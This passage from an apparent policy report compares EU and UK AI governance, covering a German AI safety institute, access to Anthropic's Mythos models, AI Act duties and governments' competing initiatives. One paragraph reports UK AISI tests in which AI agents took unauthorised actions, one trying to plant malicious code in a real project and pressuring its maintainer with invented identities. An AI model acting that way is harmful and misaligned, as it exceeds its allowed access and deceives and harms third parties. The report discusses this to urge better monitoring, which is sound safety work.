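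The hardest choice is how much DE-AISI should tell the two agencies it grew out of. One of them, the Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA), took on a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany in July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). If a developer voluntarily showed DE-AISI an unreleased model and BNetzA learned of a weakness in it, BNetzA could ask the Commission to use its enforcement powers against the developer, provided BNetzA needed that help for its own supervision. A developer that foresees this may prefer to show DE-AISI nothing. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that DE-AISI pass only general findings to the two agencies and keep what it learns about individual developers to itself.

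That is difficult while the institute consists of those agencies' own capacities, and it conflicts with the wish to save money. Bitkom asks the government to avoid structures that duplicate BSI and BNetzA, but an institute separated from the agencies will need some experts and equipment that they already have. In this case, a little duplication may be necessary to get access.

The wall creates a second problem when the institute finds a serious risk that somebody has to act on. Wählisch asks which authority could demand changes from the developer, when BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office must get involved, and when the public should be told. If DE-AISI shares only general findings, the bodies with legal powers may never learn which model is dangerous. Germany could write an exception for grave threats into its access agreements from the start. Some developers would probably object, but they would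 at least know the terms before handing over a model.

### The Franco-German agreement

In July 2026, before DE-AISI had formally opened, France and Germany agreed to strengthen their partnership on AI safety and security. Ministers signed the deal at the Franco-German Council of Ministers, a regular joint meeting of the two cabinets. It commits INESIA and DE-AISI to cooperate, with the two countries' ministries also involved, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. By early August, the German digital ministry had reported exchanges with its French and British counterparts and with the AI Office.

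Cooperation of this kind doesn't necessarily reduce duplication. Two institutes can exchange findings every month and still each negotiate access to the same model and build the same biology tests. They would save effort if one of them tested for both, or if they asked developers for access together. Germany has the more immediate need for cooperation. Pralle and colleagues note that until the country has built up its own capacity, its ability to anticipate risks from frontier AI depends substantially on what institutes abroad are willing to share.

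### Who got access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave only selected organisations access to the model, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. According to heise online's *Anthropic*, the core group was twelve technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name also took part.

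UK AISI had early access and published its results the same month. In its capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, while in its longer simulations it has to carry out a whole attack on a company network. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the simulations. Mythos was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May the institute tested a newer version, which succeeded in six of ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed.

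The rest of Europe had much less information about Mythos. Of the eight European cybersecurity authorities Politico asked, only Germany's BSI had been in contact with Anthropic. Those talks gave the BSI some insight into how Mythos worked but no chance to test it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. On 28 April, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had no access to Project Glasswing. Anthropic briefed the Bank of England, but the European Central Bank had to warn the eurozone's banks without an equivalent briefing, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026).

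Glasswing's participants found over 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, some in software that European banks and governments use. EU institutions couldn't see the findings, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, so they couldn't check whether their own systems were at risk.

In May, thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission asking for ENISA to get access. Anthropic declined an invitation to speak to members of the Parliament, saying it had come at short notice, while OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own. Commission officials then flew to San Francisco to meet Anthropic on 29 May, and within days the company agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing.

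Despite an agreement in principle, ENISA did not yet have access to Anthropic's Mythos model. "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed," an ENISA spokesperson said. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. It was also unclear whether ENISA would pay the usual Glasswing price of $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) sent to the model and $125 per million received from it.

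The American order of 12 June required a licence even for transfers of the two models within the United States, so Anthropic cut off all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Commission objected that such controls "should not be discriminatory", but on 27 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 only for certain American organisations.

UK AISI was nevertheless testing Mythos 5 by 25 July, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* shows. ENISA did not get the model until September, and the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing it. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic would say which configuration ENISA had received, although the results may depend on which safeguards were active.

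| Model | UK AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (announced 7 April 2026) | Early access; results in April and May | Offer around the end of May, with terms still open |
| Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Testing by 25 July | Testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | Tested before release | Access within about a week of release |

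By the time ENISA received Mythos 5, Anthropic had already released its successor, Mythos 5.1, and this time UK AISI had not received early access either. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given the model to comparable American organisations before its release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that no developer had previously withheld a major model from UK AISI before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. The government did not criticise Anthropic in public, and pointed out that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra.

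The September decision is also relevant to the argument over why the EU was excluded in the spring. In May, Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested that Anthropic wanted only the best outside testers, to limit leaks and bureaucracy. He told The Parliament Magazine (*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*) that UK AISI had a proven record, whereas the AI Office was "an unknown quantity". *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion*, a commentary from the American think tank CEPA, blamed European regulation and a lack of expertise, as well as Washington's mistrust of its allies.

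A good record and light regulation may well have helped Britain in April, but they were not enough in September, when UK AISI had already tested several versions of Mythos and Britain still had no general AI law. American policy is a better explanation, though only a partial one. The US government had opposed wider access in the spring, and RUSI reported that an executive order in early June provided for companies to voluntarily give it a preview of the most capable models before any other partner. But OpenAI still gave UK AISI its own new model before release in the same week, so American policy left companies some room to choose, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose differently.

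It is also unclear how much EU law helped ENISA. In May Regnier had promised that the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos once the AI Office could enforce the Act. ENISA received the model less than six weeks after those powers took effect, but the Commission hasn't said whether they played any part. Lawyers had doubted that the Act would apply. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that nobody in the EU can use, even if attackers elsewhere use it against European systems.

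### Useful repetition and waste

Repeating a test is valuable when the first tester has an interest in the result. Anthropic sold Mythos and claimed it was exceptionally good at hacking, so governments had reason to want a second opinion. UK AISI was well placed to give one. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that the institute had used the same kinds of cyber test since 2023 and could compare Mythos directly with older models. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the programmer Willison (2026) judged that UK AISI's results supported Anthropic's claim.

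A third opinion would have been useful too. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, so part of the rise from three successes in April to six in May could have been luck. Another institute could have narrowed that range by running the same attack ten or twenty more times. Willison also relays the observation that Mythos did better the more tokens the institute used. A tester with a small token budget might therefore conclude that a model is safer than it is, and the error could go unnoticed unless a second tester uses more.

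No other European institute is known to have provided that check in the spring. The nearest precedent was in late 2024, when, according to the AI Security Institute, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. By September 2026, UK AISI and ENISA had both worked on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. This could provide useful confirmation if they tested the same configurations and can compare their results.

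The clearest evidence of waste is in the pursuit of access to models. The BSI, the Commission and ENISA each held talks with Anthropic about Mythos, which UK AISI already had. The Commission had four or five meetings and made a trip to California before it received an offer. However, no European authority appears to have missed out on access because another had it. Mythos is software, so giving it to ENISA would not have stopped UK AISI from using it. Access was limited by Anthropic's caution about leaks, the EU's lack of a secure set-up and the American government.

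One person can't work full-time in both London and Berlin, so the British and German institutes could end up competing for experts. UK AISI already has over 100 technical staff, and the proposals for DE-AISI would give it roughly the same budget as the British institute. If specialists remain scarce, a second institute on that scale could drive up salaries or take people from the first. This worry is reasonable, but no case has been documented so far. The rise in pay that Pralle and colleagues cite began in 2023, long before Germany decided to recruit, and both institutes probably compete more with AI companies for staff than with each other.

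Every additional testing team also adds a risk that the tests themselves will cause harm. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran 122 tests with seven models and later found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the tests. In the worst case, an agent, an AI system that acts on its own over many steps, tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them. Wählisch credits the institute with disclosing the incident, which let others learn from it, and wants DE-AISI to monitor its agents continuously and restrict their access from the start. A new institute that runs similar tests without applying these lessons could cause similar harm.

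On the public record, Europe had too little independent testing of Mythos in 2026. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out institutes from allied countries weakens the evidence base without better preparing the United States for a crisis. The same reasoning applies inside Europe, where countries without access were relying on UK AISI for outside evidence about Mythos. On 1 September, UK AISI had no pre-release results for Mythos 5.1 to share with them.

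## How do an AI developer's legal duties differ between the EU and the UK?

No British statute requires a developer to test a frontier model or to let the government test it, so Anthropic broke no British law when it released Mythos 5.1 without first showing it to UK AISI. British duties come mostly from general laws, such as data protection law, and fall mainly on the companies that use a model rather than its developer. In the EU, a developer that offers a frontier model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to do so.

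### The AI Act's duties for the most powerful models

The AI Act sets basic duties for all general-purpose models and extra ones for the most powerful. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A developer outside the EU and the European Economic Area must also appoint a representative there, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explained in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

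The extra duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for language models is six operations per weight for each token of training text. Training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the threshold. Training a model with 100 billion weights on the same text would take about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

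A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with less of it. A developer can therefore contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

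*Article 55* of the Act sets out the extra duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards as a hostile user would, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. It must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. It must also report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The legal text, reprinted in *Article 55* by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets no deadline in days.

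These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Act covers only models that a developer places on the EU market. Research, development and prototyping before that point are outside its scope, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A model that never leaves a Californian laboratory is therefore exempt, however capable it is. The Paris Call's shutdown promise, by contrast, also covers internal use. The exemption is narrower for a developer that already sells in Europe. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a company that builds a model into its own product has also placed the model on the market, and models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exception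 for purely internal uses.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to clarify how developers could comply with it. The Commission published the code in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs this chapter decides in advance which levels of risk it will accept, then examines each model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of human control; and large-scale manipulation. It reports on the model to the AI Office around the time of release. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

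The 2025 Code also turns "without undue delay" into days, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of the model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights

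The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

About two dozen companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code went beyond the Act.

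Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it must convince the AI Office by other means. Signing the Code doesn't guarantee compliance either. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission could find that a company followed the Code and still broke the law. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act.

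### What the Commission can do since August 2026

For a year, nobody could enforce developers' EU duties. The AI Office can now demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. UK AISI has none of these powers.

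The maximum fine for a model developer is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. A developer can be fined for breaking one of its duties, supplying misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring an order.

How well the AI Office can use these powers depends partly on its staff. In 2026, lawmakers added a clause requiring the office to have adequate resources, but made this subject to the normal budget procedure. Its enforcement team of 36 would struggle to examine several new frontier models in the same month, as it might have had to in September.

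### What the digital omnibus changed

The digital omnibus on AI, the regulation that confirmed the Code's limited legal effect, amended many parts of the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) cautioned that the omnibus was neither a suspension of the Act nor a wholesale deregulation. For frontier developers that is right, because it left Article 55 and the fines for model developers unchanged.

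| Subject | Before the omnibus | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for models with systemic risk | From 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Fines for model developers | From 2 August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as sorting job applications | Rules from 2 August 2026 | Rules from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Rules from 2 August 2027 | Rules from 2 August 2028 |
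| Code of Practice | Commission could approve it by a formal act | Commission publishes an assessment only |
| Products that a developer builds on its own model | AI Office could supervise them | AI Office alone supervises most of them |

The delays concern high-risk systems, which are products or uses that could endanger people's health, safety or rights. Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* (2026), written before the omnibus became law, attributes the delays to institutional failure. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, so companies would have had to comply without an agreed way to show that they had.

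The omnibus also expanded the AI Office's role, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among the eight changes that companies should prioritise. The office is now solely responsible for most products built on a model from the same company or corporate group, such as a developer's own chatbot. It also now oversees AI in very large online platforms and search engines. For these products, it can inspect and seal business premises in the EU, order a company to explain how a system works, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the makers of these products will report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

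### Where the rules can still diverge inside the EU

Only the Commission enforces Article 55, so a model developer doesn't face 27 national interpretations of it. Differences are more likely when another company builds a product on the model. If a Portuguese firm builds a recruitment tool on an American model, Portuguese authorities will supervise it, while German authorities will supervise a similar tool from a German firm. Each country also sets its own penalty rules within the Act's limits.

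Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming these authorities, according to Diplo. The European Parliament and Council cited the slow start at national level as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. A country with few AI specialists will probably find fewer faults, and companies could come to prefer it.

The omnibus now lets governments decide whether companies may test AI in products such as cars and aircraft under real conditions, and each government can write its own framework for the tests. A company may therefore be able to run a trial in one country but not across the border.

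The largest gap is national security. A ministry that uses a commercial model only for intelligence work does not have to report failures under the Act. The developer must still report the serious incidents it knows about, but it may never learn of a failure on a classified network. The AI Office could then lack the cases that matter most for judging how dangerous a model is. Amending the Act alone would not change this, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

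### Britain relies on existing regulators

At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none works on AI alone. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) describes a February hearing at which regulators asked for more money and closer cooperation, warning that new legal powers would not be enough without them.

According to Westminster Brief, AI minister Narayan told parliament that the government relies on UK AISI, a growing industry of private companies that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use". For example, a bank that uses a model to decide on loans must obey data protection, equality and consumer law as well as banking rules, but the model's developer may have no legal duty in that case.

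Copyright is a partial exception, since it can affect training itself. But the rights holder has to sue, and British courts may have little power over training abroad. Breese reports that the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it accepted there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a developer needs a copyright policy to offer its model in the EU, wherever it trained the model.

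In September 2026, the UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights added to calls for a British AI law after taking evidence for more than a year. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it described the British legal landscape as "patchy and confused". The committee objected that developers can pass liability on to the companies that use their systems, although those companies are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. In its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it also pointed out that regulators can't test a system before release or stop the release of a dangerous one.

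The committee wants a bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, bans on some uses and prior approval for others. A single independent regulator would enforce it. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee's 20 recommendations include a duty on developers to look for risks to human rights and prevent unacceptable ones. This resembles the AI Act in outline, but the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, thought no country's current approach was fit for purpose.

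Sobel also proposed a separate law to ban developing superintelligence. The government refused to support it but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

The government answered the committee on 20 November and emphasised the role of the existing regulators. Ten days later, Burnham indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain passes its own AI law. He hopes to secure the Manchester Compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, and there is no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If ministers wait for the summit before they introduce a bill, British duties could hardly take effect before 2028, more than two years after the EU's. Burnham conceded that governments might have to start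 on safeguards before the summit.

Another bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, may bring some duties sooner, though parliament has yet to pass it. It would toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. The Prime Minister's Office says these organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers could use the bill to add requirements later, but Burnham admitted that it doesn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

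### A treaty that both sides have signed

Britain and the EU have both signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which might seem a way to connect the two systems. They were among its first signatories in September 2024, along with the United States and Norway, as Irish Tech News reported. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. When Albania signed on 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories.

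Signing the treaty mainly expresses an intention to join. The treaty binds a state or the EU only after that party has ratified it and it has entered into force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. Britain had not ratified it when ECNL, a European non-profit that works on civic freedoms, urged the government to speed up ratification in its submission *Innovation thrives when rights come first* (2025). According to *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty takes effect about three months after five parties have ratified it, including three members of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member.

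The treaty binds governments, not companies. A government that joins must make sure that AI used by it, or by companies acting on its behalf, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also address the risks from other companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must have a way to complain.

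Parties to the treaty must also assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, which could include testing them. But the treaty has no list of dangerous capabilities, no common test and no threshold at which a developer has to do more. It generally excludes research and development, lets governments exempt national security and doesn't cover defence. The EU could fulfil the treaty through the AI Act, and the UK through its existing regulators and equality law, without making developers' tests in the two places any more alike.

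### One model, two markets

Suppose an American developer with a turnover of €20 billion offers the same model in the EU and Britain, and the model is above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. At nine o'clock on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer's staff discover that intruders have copied the model's weights from a data centre in Texas. The intruders have also taken the names and chat histories of users in France and Britain. Whoever has the weights can now run the model without the developer's safeguards.

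The table applies EU and UK law as of December 2026 to a developer that has signed the Code's safety and security chapter.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| **Stolen weights:** whom to tell | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Nobody by law; UK AISI if the developer chooses |
| Deadline | Saturday 6 March | None |
| Evidence | What happened, the harm so far, the model's role and the developer's response; a full analysis of the cause later | Whatever the developer offers |
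| Maximum fine for staying silent | 3 per cent of turnover, here €600 million | None |
| **Stolen user data:** whom to tell | The responsible data protection authority | The UK data protection regulator |
| Deadline | 72 hours, so 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March | The same |
| Evidence | The kind of data, roughly how many people, the likely consequences and the remedies | The same |
| Maximum fine for staying silent | 2 per cent of turnover, here €400 million | 2 per cent of turnover, here the equivalent of €400 million |

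The duties for user data match because Britain kept the EU's data protection rules when it left and has only partly changed them since. It inherited no such rules for model weights. The developer would have to tell British officials that somebody had stolen chat histories, but not that the same people had stolen a frontier model. It might well tell UK AISI anyway, especially if the two work together regularly, but it would also have reasons to wait, such as concern for its share price or fear of attracting more attackers.

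A developer that had not signed the Code would have more discretion in the EU too. It would still have to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it could dispute whether the theft was one. Lawmakers wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems, and it covers harms such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The theft may not have caused any such harm by Monday morning.

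The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would probably not help in this case, because it would cover data centres in Britain and the theft took place in Texas. American law might do more for the developer's home state than British law does for the British government. Diplo notes that since January 2026 California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to state authorities.

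After the report, the AI Office could demand the developer's security records and, if it found a serious risk, the Commission could order the developer to take the model off the EU market. Such an order would not recover the weights, but the threat of one gives the developer a reason to cooperate. UK AISI could offer to test what the stolen model can do without its safeguards. This might be more useful in the first week, but the developer could decline.

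### Flexible complement or weak point

There is a reasonable case for leaving the UK's approach roughly as it is. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), one speaker praised Britain's testing of AI models and supported only a short law under which existing regulators would adopt common principles. The speaker feared a repeat of the Online Safety Act and did not want to still be discussing the legislation in seven years' time. The EU passed a long, detailed law and then had to postpone a large part of it, which supports the worry about delay.

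Voluntary testing has also worked better than its critics might have expected. UK AISI had access to Mythos in April, while the Commission had to ask for months. A developer that sells one model in both markets will probably use the same evaluations and much the same safeguards everywhere, because maintaining two versions costs money. British users would then benefit from the AI Act without Britain having to enforce it.

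But this benefit depends on the developer wanting to sell in the EU. A company could launch in Britain first, or stay out of the EU to avoid Article 55, and the British government would have no right to any information about a powerful model on its market. Researchers and lawmakers at an event in parliament in September therefore wanted licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for UK AISI, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*. UK AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 the same month strengthened their case.

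Britain's reliance on goodwill is easier to defend for testing than for incident reporting. When a skilled institute tests a model before release, the developer can fix the flaws and cite the results. It gains much less from reporting a theft or an accident, so goodwill is a weaker substitute for law there. Parliament could require developers to report serious incidents without introducing licences or passing a law as long as the AI Act. It might have to keep the institute separate from the regulator that receives the reports, as in Germany. Such a duty would not have given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, but in the example above it would have required the developer to tell the British government about the stolen weights.

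## Why do governments start their own initiatives instead of joining one?

A government that starts its own AI safety initiative sets the agenda and gets the credit. It gives up little, since it can usually sign other governments' texts as well. These advantages are the most plausible reason for the separate declarations of 2026. Security interests better explain why Britain, France and Germany each have a testing institute. European governments disagree less with each other about what AI safety means than they do with the United States and China. Pressure from Washington has made Europeans keener to act on their own, but it has also pulled Britain and the EU in different directions. There is hardly any evidence yet of pressure from Beijing.

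### A game with two hosts

Suppose that governments A and B have each founded a forum on AI safety and must choose which one to back. A forum is useful only if both take part, and each government would rather host. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first in each cell.

| | B backs A's forum | B backs B's forum |
|---|---|---|
| A backs A's forum | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A backs B's forum | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

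The two stable outcomes are for both governments to join A's forum or for both to join B's, because neither could then gain by switching alone. But the governments prefer different outcomes, and the payoffs don't determine which one will occur.

If the two governments choose at the same time without talking, there is also an equilibrium in which each leaves its choice to chance. Let p be the probability that A backs its own forum. B can then expect 2p from joining A and 3(1 − p) from backing its own forum. B is willing to choose by chance only if these are equal, so p = 3/5, and by symmetry B also backs its own forum with probability 3/5. Both back their own forum in 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25 of cases, and both back the other's in 2/5 × 2/5 = 4/25, so they choose different forums 52 per cent of the time. Each can expect 2 × 3/5 = 1.2, less than the 2 that the guest gets when both choose the same forum.

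In this version, governments end up with separate forums only because they fail to coordinate, and talking could prevent that. Real governments talk all the time and still end up with separate initiatives. So suppose that a government gains from hosting even when the other stays away, and that each gets 2.2 when they host separate forums. B now gets more from hosting its own forum than the 2 it would get from joining A's, and the same is true for A, so separate forums are the only equilibrium. The two governments get a total of 4.4, although they would get 5 from a shared forum.

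They could avoid this loss if the host gave the guest something worth 0.5, such as the chair of an important committee, so that each had 2.5. They could also take turns as host. A government about to be the guest would accept this if it valued next year's payoff at least a quarter as much as this year's, because 2 + 3/4 equals 2.2 + 2.2/4. The AI summits have worked roughly like this since 2023, with a new host each time.

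The model leaves out that governments can join both forums, as five did in the autumn of 2026, and that they can move first. In the original version, a government that commits to its forum before the other has decided gets its payoff of 3. The payoffs also cover only the two governments, though an accident with a frontier AI model could harm people in countries that have no forum. And nobody can measure the 2.2. The model shows only that a small private benefit from hosting can keep governments in separate forums even when they know a shared one would be worth more in total.

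The game also leaves out rivalry, because A doesn't mind what B gains. *Global AI governance* (2024), by Huw Roberts and colleagues, treats competition between states as a first-order cooperation problem. Suppose B resents each point A gains two-thirds as much as it values a point of its own. If B joins A's forum, B gains 2 points and A gains 3, so joining is worth 2 − 2/3 × 3 = 0 to B. B then has no reason to join, even if running its own forum alone gains it nothing. The paper also describes a second-order problem, that the international institutions through which states would cooperate often work badly. A government that wants a joint effort might find the existing bodies too slow and start another one.

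### Prestige and control of the agenda

Governments may start their own initiatives because the host controls the invitations, the agenda and the first draft. The best evidence is the Paris summit of February 2025, where the French hosts moved the subject from safety towards investment. Prestige may be another motive, but it is harder to demonstrate because no government admits to seeking it. All four summit declarations are named after a place in the host country, and Britain's planned agreement will be too.

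In a more combative version of this behaviour, dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of an existing one, instead of working only from within it. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) calls this "competitive regime creation", a term it takes from Julia Morse and Robert Keohane.

The European initiatives of 2026 mostly do not challenge existing institutions. Finland and Norway did not attack an existing body. The Paris signatories credited the Finnish-Norwegian Call with laying the groundwork, and they want to use the International Network to make test results comparable. Britain plans to negotiate the Manchester Compact within the G20, which has existed for decades.

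The same events can also be read more generously, as stages of one project shaped by different governments. The G20 presidency rotates, so Britain would have held it in 2027 anyway, and almost any government in that position would propose something. Finland and Norway shared the credit for their text, which is an odd choice for leaders who mainly want prestige. Macron brought in the companies that the September text had only addressed.

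Friendly words and separate names are consistent with both a shared project and a wish to control the agenda, so what the governments do next will be more informative. If they share a project, UK AISI will probably base its forthcoming standards on the evaluation framework that Britain signed up to in Paris. If Britain writes a second framework for the G20, control of the agenda becomes the better explanation.

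### Different ideas of what AI safety is

Governments may also stay apart because they mean different things by "safety". A government would gain less from joining a forum that defines safety differently than it does. Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that the EU, the United States and China govern different things, even though all three talk about safety and risk.

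The researchers collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, US Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Software merged fixed expressions such as "high risk" into single terms, then recorded which terms appeared together within a moving window of 15 terms in each set of texts. The researchers used these pairs to build a network for each jurisdiction, and measured how many links each term had and how strongly it was tied to other influential terms.

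They also scored how closely each term was associated with "safety". The score compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

score = ln[P(x,y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −ln P(x,y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always appear together.

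| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms with the most links | High risk; AI system | Risk; AI | Safety/security (one word in Chinese); AI |
| Terms most tied to other influential terms | Conformity assessment; notified body | Education; employment | Generated content; labelling |
| Terms closest to "safety" | Health (0.517); security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383); reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242); evaluation (0.226) |

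Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, for instance through notified bodies, which are organisations that check products before they go on sale. The United States treats AI as a system to make reliable, sector by sector, and China treats it as infrastructure that must support social order. They call the result "structural incommensurability". Officials can understand each other and want to cooperate, but the same word leads to different procedures in each jurisdiction, and there is no rule for converting the result of one procedure into the result of another.

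The researchers acknowledge several limits. Policy texts show how governments intend to act, which may differ from what officials do. The study covers three years and three powers, and leaves out Britain and other middle powers. Its American texts also include an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The American result is also weak because "robustness" and "reliability" each seem to occur only once in the processed American texts, close to the word "safety", and both may come from the same passage. A term that occurs once falls into 15 successive windows, and each of these terms falls into exactly 15. The published scores imply about 2,000 windows for the United States and roughly 7,400 for the EU. The European link between safety and health is much better supported, with 715 shared windows, though many of them may come from the AI Act's stock phrase "health,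 safety and fundamental rights".

The thesis that governments use the word "AI" for different things also fits frontier models less well than other kinds of AI. UK AISI and ENISA both tested Mythos 5, and the US government restricted access to it. These governments disagreed about who should have the model, but they were dealing with the same one. The thesis fits better for European rules on recruitment software and Chinese rules on labelling generated content.

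Different legal ideas of safety can't explain the split within Europe either. Finland, France and Germany are all subject to the AI Act, but Finland signed both of the autumn's texts, France signed only the Paris Call, and Germany signed only the Finnish-Norwegian text.

Britain may have changed its vocabulary for political reasons. The government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name three days after the Paris summit, too quickly for its philosophy to have changed. More generally, governments may choose words that suit their interests and partners at the time rather than words that reflect a philosophy. Guo and Zhang's method cannot distinguish between the two explanations because it records which words appear together, not why officials chose them.

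### Domestic industry and national security

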